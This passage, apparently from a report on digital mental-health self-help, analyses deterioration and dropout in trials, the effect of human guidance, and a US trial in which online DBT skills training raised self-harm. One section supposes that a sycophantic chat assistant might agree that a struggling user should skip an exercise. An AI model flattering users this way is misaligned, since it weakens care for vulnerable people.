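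Finding a vulnerable subgroup would raise the lower limit. Suppose that, in a subgroup containing a quarter of users, 10 per cent deteriorated with the programme and 6 per cent without it. The programme must then have harmed at least 4 per cent of that subgroup, or 1 per cent of all users, even if the overall average still favoured it. The lower limit remains at zero because no clear moderators have been found. Subgroup results cannot reduce the upper limit, which would require someone to examine individual cases and rule out the programme as a cause.

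These limits cover only harm that moves a person across the deterioration threshold. They exclude a user who improved by two points with the programme but would have improved by eight without it, and a user who would have got worse anyway but got much worse because of the programme. The limits are also calculated as if 5.8 and 9.1 per cent were exact, but both figures have sampling error and depend on what happened to the people lost to follow-up.

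### People who gave no final score

In the 13 depression trials, 630 of the 2,220 programme users (28.4 per cent) gave no final score, compared with 347 of the 1,585 controls (22 per cent). *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders*, a synthesis of 168 trials, also found that dropout was often higher in the programme groups. One likely reason is that people on a waiting list stay in the trial because they are still waiting to receive the programme.

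Some people leave a programme because they feel better and see no need to continue, and others leave because they feel worse. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, an interview study, a woman who had used an insomnia programme said that tracking a bad night sometimes made it harder to sleep the next night. She stayed and found the programme effective. If she had left in the early weeks, a trial would have recorded her outcome as missing.

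Karyotaki and colleagues filled in missing results by multiple imputation. Software predicted each missing result from the person's recorded characteristics, with some random variation, and repeated this 100 times. The researchers then analysed each completed dataset and combined the results. The method assumes that people who left fared like people with similar records who stayed, so it will miss anyone who left because they were deteriorating if their earlier answers showed no sign of it.

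As a check, the researchers analysed only the people who had given a final score. Among them, 6.1 per cent of programme users and 9.1 per cent of controls had deteriorated, close to the rates in the main analysis. However, this check is not fully independent of the main analysis. For the overall programme rate to be 5.8 per cent, the imputed rate for dropouts must have been about 5 per cent, slightly lower than the rate among people who stayed. If dropouts in fact did much worse, both analyses would understate how often people deteriorated.

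A more useful check is to ask how badly the programme's dropouts would have to fare to cancel its advantage. Assume that control dropouts deteriorated as often as the controls who stayed:

1. At the control group's rate of 9.1 per cent, 202 of the 2,220 programme users would have deteriorated.
2. Of the 1,590 who gave a final score, 6.1 per cent did, which is 97 people.
3. The remaining 105 would have to come from the 630 dropouts, a rate of 16.7 per cent.

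So the programme's dropouts would have to deteriorate nearly three times as often as the users who stayed for the advantage to disappear. The difference would stop being statistically significant much sooner, when roughly 9 per cent of dropouts deteriorated, assuming the uncertainty in the estimate stayed about the same. The estimate of a protective effect is therefore fairly robust, but its statistical significance is much less so.

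The answer also depends on how many of the control dropouts got worse. The programme group had only slightly more dropouts, so if dropouts deteriorated at the same rate in both groups, that rate would have to reach about 42 per cent to cancel the programme's advantage. Heavy dropout does little to distort the comparison unless people leave the two groups for different reasons. For instance, users might quit the programme because a lesson upset them, while controls might merely forget to answer an email.

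A rate of 16.7 per cent is conceivable, since it is close to the rate in Rozental's control groups. Indirect evidence suggests that dropouts may do somewhat worse than average. Rozental told The Hospitalist that people who were younger, had no university degree or were not in a relationship might be better off in face-to-face treatment, at least for preventing deterioration. Younger people also complete less of these programmes, according to *An individual participant data meta-analysis of predictors of adherence to internet-based interventions*, which covered 71 trials and 8,082 people. In the MindDoc trial, dropouts were younger and reported more difficulties in personality functioning, but their symptoms at the start were no worse. Contrary to Rozental's comment about education, the people who deteriorated in that trial tended to be more educated. This evidence falls well short of establishing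 a threefold difference. Imputation can in any case allow for age, which every trial records, but not for events that nobody recorded, such as a crisis in week three.

The harshest way to test how much missing scores matter is to count everyone who drops out as having deteriorated. In one of the guided trials that Dülsen and Baumeister reviewed, this raised the programme group's rate from 3 to 12.1 per cent. In another it raised the rate from 0 to 11 per cent, while the control group stayed at 0 because nobody had left it. This method inflates the rate more in whichever group has more dropouts, so its results are a worst case and not an estimate. In the depression trials, assuming that all programme dropouts deteriorated and that no control dropouts did would give rates of 33 per cent for programme users and 7 per cent for controls. The reverse assumptions would give 4 per cent for programme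 users and 29 per cent for controls.

At the end of the five-week programme tested by Matsumoto and colleagues, 30 per cent of the digital group had no score on the main outcome, a measure of anxiety about being looked at, compared with 10.7 per cent of the book group and 7.5 per cent of the waiting list. The researchers used a more graduated test, recalculating the results assuming that missing people had done worse than imputation predicted by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 of a standard deviation. The digital programme's average benefit remained under the smallest penalty, but some of its comparisons lost statistical significance under the larger two. The book's benefit remained under all three. Trials could report deterioration rates under a similar range of penalties, so that readers can decide which is realistic.

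The MindDoc researchers took a third approach to average scores, trimming the best or worst results from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups had lost a comparable share of people. After eight weeks, the app's advantage on the PHQ-9 was estimated at between 1.1 and 2.3 points. After six months, the range included zero. These limits apply to averages, so the trial's deterioration rates still describe only the people who answered.

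### Ordinary use

Far more people drop out of programmes outside trials than in them. Even in research studies, dropout from depression programmes averaged 74 per cent without support, 38 per cent with guidance and 28 per cent with direct support from a therapist, according to an older review summarised in *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions*. Dropping out of the lessons is not the same as failing to return the final questionnaire, and Dülsen and Baumeister found that most trials did not make clear which one "dropout" referred to. Researchers running a trial can still email someone who has abandoned the lessons, but users of a public app often stop doing the lessons and answering questionnaires at the same time.

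In a hypothetical service with 10,000 users, 74 per cent never give a second score. Of the 2,600 who do, 159 (6.1 per cent) have deteriorated. If the other 7,400 deteriorated at the same rate, the overall rate is also 6.1 per cent. If they deteriorated at the 16.7 per cent calculated above, it is about 14 per cent. The overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6 per cent, if none of them deteriorated, to 76 per cent, if all of them did. In every case, a dashboard based only on users with a second score would show "6 per cent of users deteriorated".

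Users of a public app also differ from trial participants, because app stores do not screen people as trials do. Of 4,057 people who consented to take part in the MindDoc trial, 1,045 reached randomisation. The researchers excluded anyone with severe depression, severe anxiety, acute suicidal thoughts, or a history of bipolar disorder, psychosis or substance use disorder. Among the participants who stayed in the trial, those who deteriorated had started with more severe symptoms and had received less outpatient treatment, which suggests that an unscreened population would do worse. Karyotaki and colleagues found no such link with severity, so this concern is reasonable but not established. Screening by questionnaire also misses some people who meet the exclusion criteria. Matsumoto and colleagues had excluded students with a history of suicide attempts, but discovered during the trial that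 one member of the control group had made past attempts and was currently suicidal.

Trials also add human contact, even when the programme is described as unguided. A coordinator helped MindDoc participants install the app. The Japanese students had the study explained to them in person and then received automated reminders once or twice a week. Someone who downloads an app outside a trial gets none of this. They may also give up after one twenty-minute lesson, which is hardly long enough for a programme to do much harm or good.

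Published rates from routine services are lower than those from trials. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* found a pooled average of 2.9 per cent (interval 1.9 to 4.3 per cent), but only seven of its studies (41 per cent) reported deterioration. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care* reports reliable deterioration in 41 of 1,099 patients (3.7 per cent) at a Finnish service. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* reports 3.8 per cent for a German online service, across all the service's formats, which differ in how much guidance they include.

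These figures are weak evidence that ordinary use is safer than a trial. Many of the services in the pooled review employed coaches, and GET.ON refers users whose symptoms worsen to more intensive care. None of the three figures is limited to people who used a programme entirely alone, and without a control group we can't tell how many would have deteriorated anyway. The way the Finnish service handled missing scores may also have lowered its deterioration rate. To calculate recovery, it used each patient's last available score as their final score. If it counted deterioration the same way, anyone who left before getting worse was counted as unchanged. Only 385 of the 894 patients in the recovery analysis had completed the treatment.

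A provider of an unguided programme should publish, next to its deterioration rate, how many people started, how many gave a second score and when, and what the rate would be if the missing users had deteriorated two or three times as often as the rest. It can also contact a random sample of those who left. A few hundred replies from people who stopped after the second lesson would narrow the range of plausible rates far more than thousands of additional scores from people who finished.

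## Whether human guidance lowers the risk

It is still uncertain whether guidance, in which somebody follows each user's progress, prevents deterioration, mainly because the trials that compare guided and unguided programmes directly are too small. Those trials show that guidance improves average results a little. Guided programmes for depression also have lower published deterioration rates than unguided ones.

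### Guided programmes against control groups

Ebert and colleagues pooled records from 18 trials of guided self-help for depression, with 1,123 people in the programme groups and 956 in the control groups. By the end of treatment, 3.36 per cent of users had deteriorated beyond the reliable change threshold, compared with 7.60 per cent of controls. The risk ratio was 0.47, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.75. Counting only people whose scores had risen by at least half gave a similar ratio. A correction for small trials that might have gone unpublished raised the ratio to 0.58, a weaker effect.

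The protection may not last. In the four comparisons with follow-up of six months or more, 6.0 per cent of programme users had deteriorated, against 5.3 per cent of controls. With only 594 people, that result is consistent with anything from halving the risk to nearly tripling it.

Education was the only characteristic that clearly changed the result. Among people who had gone no further than high school, 10.15 per cent deteriorated with a guided programme and 6.34 per cent without one. Among more educated people, the figures were 3.66 and 8.07 per cent. The difference among less educated people could easily be due to chance, since the interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.53 to 5.61. If their figures were exact, the programmes would have harmed at least 3.8 per cent of the less educated users.

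The difference between the two education groups was statistically significant (p = .03), but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers tested twelve characteristics. If none of them mattered, the chance of at least one such result would still be about 46 per cent, assuming independent tests. The researchers suggest that some users struggled with the reading, or that low education went along with poverty, poor health and less access to care. If reading were the problem, unguided users should have had even more trouble, but Karyotaki and colleagues found no clear effect of education in the unguided trials. Less educated users were as likely as others to improve because of the programme, so Ebert and colleagues recommend monitoring them closely rather than excluding them. That seems right even if the difference between the education groups was due to chance.

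### Why 3.6 and 5.8 per cent are not comparable

Other papers tend to quote the guided and unguided rates together. *Help or harm?*, a study of an online programme for gambling problems, gives the range for depression as 3.6 to 5.8 per cent. A reader could easily conclude that guidance prevents more than a third of deteriorations. The 3.6 per cent figure may be a slip, because Ebert and colleagues give it in their discussion but give 3.36 per cent in their abstract and results.

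The larger problem is that the two rates come from separate sets of trials. A third of the guided comparisons tested something other than CBT, such as problem-solving therapy, and about half included only people with a confirmed diagnosis of major depression. Ebert and colleagues also used the lower of the two thresholds on the Beck Depression Inventory, and correcting for this would widen the gap between the rates. The rates differed even in the control groups, where nobody had a programme, at 7.6 and 9.1 per cent.

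Comparing each programme group with its own controls is fairer. The risk ratio is 0.47 for guided programmes and about 0.64 for unguided ones. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.73, with an interval of roughly 0.42 to 1.28, so adding guidance to an unguided programme might cut the risk of deterioration by more than half or raise it by about a quarter. The calculation also assumes that the two sets of control groups are interchangeable, which is doubtful.

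### Trials that compare the two formats

The largest comparison, *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021), analysed the individual records of 8,107 people from 36 trials. It used a network meta-analysis, which combines trials that compare two treatments directly with trials that compare each treatment with the same kind of control. Guided programmes lowered the final PHQ-9 score by 3.3 points more than a waiting list did, and unguided programmes by 2.5 points more, which implies an advantage of 0.8 points for guidance. The network's overall estimate was also 0.8 points (interval 0.2 to 1.4). The direct comparisons alone gave 0.6 points, and their interval included zero.

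The estimated advantage of guidance fell to 0.1 points at six months and zero at twelve. It was also larger for people who were more depressed at the start. In the researchers' hypothetical examples, guidance lowers the predicted final score by 2.2 points for an unemployed 35-year-old woman who starts at 25, but by only 0.2 for an employed 55-year-old man who starts at 10. Guidance made little or no difference for people who started between 5 and 9. A service with few guides should therefore assign them to its most depressed users first.

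These are differences in average scores, and the main results do not include deterioration rates. If guidance lowered every user's final score by 0.8 points, a deterioration rate of 5.8 per cent would fall to about 4.5 per cent, assuming that changes in score are normally distributed around the average improvement of five points seen in the unguided groups. But a guide might instead mostly help the few people who are getting worse. Preventing an eight-point rise in two users out of every hundred would lower the average by only 0.16 points, so a small average benefit is compatible with a large reduction in deterioration.

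A Swedish trial counted the people who got worse. In *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy*, Maroti, Ljungdahl and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 154 adults with persistent physical symptoms, such as pain and fatigue, to a guided or unguided version of a ten-week programme. Its exercises ask people to notice and express feelings they have been avoiding, partly by writing about painful events. The guided group received weekly written feedback from a therapist, and the unguided group had only technical support.

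Physical symptoms rose by at least 50 per cent in eight people in the unguided group and five in the guided group (p = .29). The researchers report these 13 people as 8.4 per cent of all participants, but only 107 participants had scores from both before and after treatment. Among them, the rates were 14.8 per cent without guidance and 9.4 per cent with it. The published p value matches a one-sided test on those 107 people, and a two-sided test gives about .56. The odds ratio is 0.60 in favour of guidance, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.97, so the trial provides very little evidence on whether guidance prevents worsening.

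Ten weeks after treatment, participants also completed a questionnaire about negative effects. They reported 784 effects and attributed 591 (75.4 per cent) to the treatment. Of those, 348 were at least moderate in severity and 23 had the highest severity rating. Participants with guidance attributed 73.1 per cent of their negative effects to treatment, compared with 78.5 per cent for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The totals count effects rather than people, so one person may have reported many. They also include effects such as sadness and unpleasant memories, which the researchers think may be a normal part of facing avoided feelings.

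*Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* (Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues, 2025) describes another Swedish trial, in which 28 people received a five-week programme with guidance and 27 received it without. The researchers recorded unwanted effects every week. The guided group made 17 reports of adverse events and the unguided group 21, all mild and temporary. Increased worry was the most common complaint in both groups, but only the unguided group reported increased stress (seven times) and depressive symptoms (three times). These numbers are too small to establish a difference, especially as the same person could report a problem in several weeks.

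Other comparisons measured only benefit. Linardon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders*, pooled ten direct comparisons and found that guidance improved symptoms by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. *Guided and unguided internet-delivered psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety disorder* reports a small to moderate advantage for guidance at the end of treatment. Maroti and colleagues report that this advantage was no longer significant at six or twelve months.

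### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that the true deterioration rates were 3.6 per cent with guidance and 5.8 per cent without. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number of people needed in each group is then

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.036 × 0.964 + 0.058 × 0.942) ÷ (0.058 − 0.036)²,

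or about 1,450. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If a quarter of participants gave no final score, the trial would have to enrol more than 1,900 people per group. If guidance lowered the rate only to 4.5 per cent, as in the calculation above, it would need about 4,500 per group with complete scores.

No trial described here enrolled close to the 2,900 people the calculation requires. The emotional awareness trial, with 154 people, had about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a difference between deterioration rates of 3.6 and 5.8 per cent. The largest direct comparison in the 2021 network had 1,089 people and about a two-in-five chance. Together, the network's five direct comparisons enrolled 2,016 people, some of them in control groups. Still, the quickest way to improve the evidence would be to return to the network's individual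 records and count deterioration with a single threshold. This would also bring in the trials that compared only one format with a control group.

Trials could also underestimate what guidance would add in ordinary use, because for ethical reasons they give unguided participants some protection, which makes the guided and unguided groups more alike. Everyone in the emotional awareness trial filled in a symptom scale each week, and unguided participants could contact a research coordinator in a crisis. Wahlund and colleagues gave the unguided group and the waiting list a telephone number to call if their symptoms became worse. Someone who downloads an app at home may have neither regular symptom checks nor anyone to contact.

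### What guides do

A guide can keep people working through the programme, adjust the exercises, notice when someone is getting worse and refer them to other care. The trials tested these tasks together, so it is unclear which of them matter for safety.

The strongest evidence for guidance is that it improves adherence. In the 2021 network meta-analysis, people completed an average of 76 per cent of a guided programme and 54 per cent of an unguided one. But higher adherence may not explain lower rates of deterioration, because the number of lessons completed made no clear difference in the unguided trials. In the eating disorder trials, guidance improved symptoms without reducing dropout.

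Automated encouragement has had mixed results. Amarti, Ciharova and colleagues (2025), in *Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood*, randomly assigned 106 adults to a four-week course with a virtual coach, with personalised phone messages, or with no added support. Those who started the course visited an average of 23.1 of its 55 pages with the coach, 20.6 with the messages and 25.0 with no added support, so neither addition increased use. Most participants had mild symptoms and were already motivated, which left less room for encouragement to help. The researchers cite another trial, among employees with mild depressive symptoms, in which a chatbot raised completion from 19.2 to 34.8 per cent. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* reports that, in earlier research, human guidance had a slight advantage over technological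 guidance in both symptoms and adherence.

Encouragement can also backfire. One of Amarti's participants gave up because the app's repeated reminders about feeling down made them feel worse. The algorithm for personalised messages chose whether to inform, encourage or affirm people based partly on whether they had rated their mood after earlier messages. It therefore favoured messages that prompted ratings, which may not be the ones that made people feel better.

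Noticing that a user is getting worse is probably more important for safety, but these trials do not isolate its effect. A guide who reads a user's messages may learn things that a symptom scale doesn't cover, such as Marta's first panic attack. The pattern of messages may also be informative. *Participant Adherence and Contact Behavior in a Guided Internet Intervention* mentions anecdotal evidence that people who write to their therapist a lot tend to improve less. Software can also detect rising scores, but somebody still has to decide what to do about them.

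That decision may be to refer the person elsewhere, as the service in *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* does. Referral could help people without lowering the published deterioration rate. If a guide had referred Marta to a doctor in week seven, she might still have scored 18 in week ten, but she would already have been getting treatment.

Guides can also adapt the work. *Help or harm?* notes that most self-help programmes cannot adjust to a user's education or to worsening symptoms. In the emotional awareness trial, therapists sent each person about 16 messages, commenting on their homework and reassuring them that difficulties were normal. Yet less educated users in Ebert's trials deteriorated more often than the others even with guidance. If they had trouble with reading, written feedback may not have suited them.

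The guide's qualifications do not seem to matter much. The 2021 network found no strong evidence that results differed between licensed therapists, psychology students and trained lay people. But contact with other people is not enough on its own. *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms*, a trial of unguided programmes, found that adding a peer discussion forum did not improve outcomes and may have made them slightly worse.

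### What a chat assistant can replace

A chat assistant can do part of a guide's work. It can explain an exercise in simpler language as often as the user asks, which might help people who find the written lessons hard. It can also suggest a smaller task when the original one is too much, but it may adjust the exercise badly. If Marta says that planning pleasant activities is pointless, a good guide might suggest a ten-minute walk and ask about it next week, whereas a sycophantic assistant might agree that she should skip the exercise.

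An assistant can also encourage people to continue, although the trials of automated support give little reason to expect a large or dependable effect. It is unclear what adherence would mean for a general-purpose assistant, because there is no course to finish. A deployer should not count frequent return visits as evidence that the assistant is providing guidance, since heavy use can also signal distress.

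A chat assistant's resemblance to a human guide is most misleading when it comes to noticing decline and referring people to care. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in which users rated its empathy and trustworthiness about as highly as those of human therapists. Users who feel understood may reasonably assume that their decline would be noticed. But with most general-purpose assistants, nobody has a baseline score to compare with the current one, and nobody is responsible for checking. The assistant may display a crisis line's number, but a referral also requires someone to pass on the relevant information and find out whether the person got help. The false impression could itself cause harm if it leads people to put off seeking care.

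Deployers should also be careful about applying good results from chatbot trials to their own assistants. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a systematic review, found that 18 studies included some human support, such as a clinician or a supervising teacher, and only eight tested a chatbot without any. Results from the 18 supported studies cannot establish that an assistant is safe without that support.

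Language models may be more useful in helping guides look after more people. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) points out that therapists in internet-based CBT spend their time both reading patients' messages and writing replies. A model could draft the replies for a therapist to check. But if the service also has the model read the messages instead of the therapist, it removes the part of guidance most likely to show that someone is getting worse.

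## Self-help that left people worse off than no programme

Unguided programmes lower the average risk of deterioration, but at least one large trial of online self-help found an increase in a more serious outcome, self-harm. Gregory Simon, Susan Shortreed and colleagues offered online skills training to thousands of American outpatients who had frequent suicidal thoughts, and more of them harmed themselves than in a comparison group that was not offered it. Their paper in the medical journal JAMA, *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), is strong evidence that a carefully designed digital programme can do harm.

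### A trial in people with suicidal thoughts

The skills came from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured treatment with individual and group sessions that reduces repeat self-harm among people who volunteer for trials. The online version taught four skills: mindfulness, observing a painful emotion without judging it, acting against the urge that comes with the emotion, and paced breathing. Users watched videos, some by people who had been suicidal themselves, and could fill in worksheets between visits. Coaches with clinical training sent messages encouraging users to practise and reminding them to return, so the programme was not strictly unguided. But the reminders came only every month or two, and users had much less human contact than in ordinary DBT.

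Simon, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*, set out the design in advance. The four health systems that eventually took part already used the PHQ-9 routinely. Its ninth question asks how often the person has been bothered by thoughts of death or self-harm. Software identified adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day" and randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group was offered the skills training. The second was offered care management, in which a clinician regularly assessed their suicide risk and encouraged them to attend appointments. The third continued with usual care and was never contacted by the researchers. Everyone could still use all the ordinary services.

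The researchers assigned 18,882 people without first asking for consent, because a trial limited to people who wanted outreach could not show what happens when a health system offers it to everyone at risk. They then searched medical records and death data for self-harm in the 18 months after assignment.

Few people used the skills training for long. Simon and Shortreed (2021) reported in a talk about the trial, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, that 38.8 per cent of the skills group ever took part, 12.3 per cent were still involved after three months, and 1.9 per cent after nine. Care management attracted fewer people (30.9 per cent) but kept 16.8 per cent beyond nine months.

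Over the 18 months, 206 people in the skills group harmed themselves, compared with 172 in the care management group and 162 in usual care. Allowing for people who left the health systems early, the proportions were 3.92, 3.27 and 3.10 per cent. The figure for usual care also appears as 3.27 per cent in the paper's abstract, apparently by mistake. The researchers compared the groups using hazard ratios, which divide the rate of first self-harm events in one group by the rate in another. They used 97.5 per cent confidence intervals, slightly wider than usual, because they made two comparisons.

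| Outcome | Skills training against usual care | Care management against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Any self-harm, fatal or not | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Self-harm leading to death or hospital admission | 1.34 (0.94 to 1.91) | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.51) |
| Broader definition, including some injuries and poisonings not recorded as self-harm | 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41) | 1.10 (0.92 to 1.33) |

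About one extra person therefore harmed themselves for every 120 people offered skills training. If the invitations had no effect on people who ignored or declined them, all the extra harm occurred among the 38.8 per cent who took part, at a rate of about one extra person in every 47.

### How far to trust the result

The interval for the main result only just excludes no effect, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. Simon and Shortreed also considered whether the programme had changed what was recorded. Someone in contact with a coach might be more willing to go to hospital after self-harm, or to admit that an injury was deliberate.

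The other two outcomes in the table were planned checks for biased recording. People have less choice about seeking care after severe self-harm, so biased recording should affect that outcome less, yet its estimated increase was no smaller. The broader definition depends less on whether the person admitted intent, and its estimated increase was smaller. Some of the main result could have come from better recording, or accidental injuries could have diluted a real effect. Neither check was statistically significant alone. A real increase in self-harm is more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

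The effect of skills training did not clearly differ by frequency of suicidal thoughts, health system, diagnosis, past self-harm, recent use of mental health services or any other factor the researchers examined. A service therefore could not have avoided the problem by excluding an obvious high-risk group.

According to NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), the risk was lowest among people who declined the offer and highest among those who started but stopped within three months. Those who never replied, or who continued for longer, were in between. At least some of this pattern probably reflects who stopped, rather than harm from a brief, disappointing encounter with the programme. People chose whether to stop, and those in the worst state may have been the most likely to do so. The same pattern also appeared in the care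 management group, where overall risk was not clearly higher than in usual care.

Simon and colleagues suggested that some patients found such limited help unsatisfying and became more discouraged, according to *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour*, a post on the research blog The Mental Elf. The post also criticises the decision to take four skills from a larger therapy and teach them without meeting anyone in person. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon argued that the problem may have been how the programmes were delivered rather than the therapies behind them. They may well be right, but a provider deciding whether to release a programme has to judge the version people will get.

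Simon and Shortreed asked whether they had "skipped a step" by offering a light version of therapy to thousands of people who had not asked for it, when earlier trials had given intensive therapy to a few hundred motivated volunteers. Simon has also said that the team had no real-time feedback on how patients were receiving its messages, and should not have kept contacting people who found the messages unhelpful.

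### Why a symptom scale would have missed it

The researchers did not ask participants to complete follow-up questionnaires, so nobody knows how their depression scores changed. If the health systems had introduced the skills training without a trial and compared PHQ-9 scores before and after, they would probably have seen an improvement from regression to the mean alone, because everyone entered the study just after reporting frequent suicidal thoughts.

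The additional self-harm involved about 0.8 per cent of the people offered the programme, so it would hardly have affected the group's average PHQ-9 score. Even if each of those people had finished ten points higher as a result, the average would have risen by only 0.08 points.

Counting reliable deterioration would not have solved the problem. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so a person who self-harmed in month five could have a lower score by month 18. Its self-harm question covers thoughts, not acts. A third of participants had already given the highest possible answer to that question, and the others could rise by only one point. A questionnaire inside the programme would also have missed anyone who had died and most of the people who stopped within three months, the group with the highest risk.

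Recording self-harm itself would have been much better, but still not enough without a control group. The researchers assumed when planning the trial that 3.8 per cent of people in usual care would attempt suicide within 18 months. On its own, the skills group's rate of 3.92 per cent would have looked almost exactly as expected. It was worrying only because the rate in the usual-care group was lower than assumed.

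A clinician could not have found the problem by reading the 206 case records either. There were about 45 more events than the usual-care rate would predict, but no one could tell from the records which ones were the extra events. Simon and colleagues therefore decided in their protocol not to judge whether each suicide attempt was related to the intervention, and instead relied on comparing the groups three times a year.

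Even that system was flawed, because one health system's ethics board had ruled that the interim comparisons must leave out people who had actively refused a programme. Those people had the lowest risk, so leaving them out made both programmes look more dangerous than they were. In spring 2019 the comparison crossed the threshold for a warning. The statisticians then added the refusers back, as the rules allowed after a warning, and the difference fell below the threshold. The independent safety board let the trial continue, and the increase in the skills group became statistically significant only in the final analysis. Simon and Shortreed now say that interim checks should include everyone who was randomised. They also note that the board had very little information early on because death data arrived late and the outcome was rare.

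### A workbook for students who ruminate

A much smaller trial suggests that standard self-help exercises can backfire for one kind of user. In *When self-help is no help* (2010), the psychologist Gerald Haeffel randomly assigned 72 first-year university students, whose thinking style put them at risk of depression, to one of three workbooks. The first taught the traditional cognitive skills of identifying and disputing negative thoughts, the second took a different cognitive approach, and the third taught academic skills.

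Some students tended to ruminate, or dwell repeatedly on their distress, and had also experienced stress. Among them, those given the traditional workbook ended with more depressive symptoms than those given either of the other workbooks, and the difference remained four months later. Haeffel had predicted this result, which makes it more credible than a subgroup effect found by searching the data afterwards. But with about 24 students per workbook, each group can have included only a handful of heavy ruminators under stress. The finding needs to be replicated in a larger study before anyone uses it as a reason to keep ruminators away from unguided CBT.

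Later research on rumination is consistent with this idea but does not confirm it. *A systematic review of the effects of rumination-focused cognitive behavioral therapy* says that traditional CBT may be less effective when it does not address rumination, but a treatment can be less effective for some people without making them worse.

### What the mood-monitoring review can show

Many apps ask people to rate their mood every day or week. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 77 studies in which people with depression or bipolar disorder did this for at least three months. Only 15 studies reported adverse events, and only three used a validated measure to look for them. Where studies gave usable figures, the pooled rate of adverse events possibly related to monitoring was 4.2 per cent. About 4 per cent of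 people found monitoring burdensome or stressful, and about 2 per cent felt it had worsened their mood.

These percentages do not show how often monitoring causes harm. The 2 per cent figure comes from four non-randomised studies of people whose moods would have fluctuated anyway. Studies that reported adverse events tended to identify them from dropouts, which misses anyone who felt worse but continued. There were also signs of publication bias, and there is no way to tell whether adverse events occurred in the studies that did not report on them.

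Only three randomised trials allowed a comparison with people who did not monitor their mood. Those who did had 3.38 times the odds of finding the study burdensome or stressful, but the interval (0.61 to 18.80) is compatible with anything from a modest reduction to a very large increase.

The review is less reliable on serious events. It concludes that monitoring had no significant association with hospital admission (p = .26), but that p value comes from a test of whether admission rates differed between the three studies. The calculation does not compare people who monitored with people who did not. The researchers also left relapse out of the pooled analysis because rates of 40 to 60 per cent seemed too high to be due to monitoring. Monitoring could not plausibly cause most of those relapses, but it could still raise the rate from, say, 45 to 50 per cent. The review does show that researchers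 seldom looked for harm and that some users dislike monitoring enough to report it.

### How self-help might cause harm

**Fixing people's attention on their symptoms** is the mechanism with the most support, though that support is modest. Haeffel's trial is the only randomised evidence described here, and it did not measure whether the workbook made students dwell more on their symptoms. In the mood-monitoring review, participants in two studies described the ratings as an unwelcome reminder of their illness. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that people who watch their scores fall and feel unable to do anything about it may become more distressed, but they call such mechanisms speculative.

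Evidence from rumination-focused CBT suggests that paying attention to symptoms is not harmful in itself. This therapy asks people to monitor their rumination, notice what triggers it and switch to something more constructive. *A parallel-group randomized controlled trial of a culturally adapted, rumination-focused cognitive-behavioral therapy* cites meta-analyses in which CBT aimed at repetitive negative thinking worked at least as well as general CBT. The risk may lie in noticing symptoms without having anything useful to do next. A trial could test this by giving one group mood ratings alone and another the same ratings with a specific action to take.

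**Exercises done wrongly.** Haeffel thought that rumination might prevent people from successfully disputing their negative thoughts without a trained professional. A student might, for example, write down ten reasons for feeling worthless and never question them. This interpretation is reasonable, but no group in the trial used the same workbook with a professional's help, so the trial could not test whether that help would have prevented the problem.

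The Swedish trial *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms* shows that a lack of correction does not make programmes harmful on average. Its 2,477 participants included two treatment groups who received no feedback on their exercises, and both improved more than the waiting-list group. Of the people who answered a question about guidance afterwards, 59 per cent would have preferred it, and some described feeling alone with difficult thoughts. But the trial excluded people with severe depression or marked suicidal thoughts, who might be harmed more by an exercise that goes wrong.

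**Self-blame.** Users may blame themselves when an exercise fails, as Marta did after lesson four. The suggestion that patients in the suicide prevention trial became discouraged fits this hypothesis, and so does the high risk among people who stopped early. But nobody asked those people why they had stopped or whom they blamed, so there is almost no direct evidence for it. Programmes could easily start collecting some by asking a short question when someone quits.

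The suicide prevention trial provides direct evidence against delay in seeking care as the explanation for its result. The Mental Elf reports that people in all three groups used other mental health services to a similar extent over 12 months. Some people could still have delayed seeking help during a crisis, but the similar totals make it unlikely that many used the skills training in place of ordinary care.

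That finding may not apply to an app that anyone can download. The trial's participants were insured and already seeing a doctor or therapist, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention*, a summary from a US suicide prevention centre, notes that all of them had access to specialist care. Self-help could lead people who have never spoken to a professional about their depression to put off a first appointment. To test this, researchers would have to randomise people who are not yet in care and record how long each group takes to start it.

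## Asking users about harm and judging its cause

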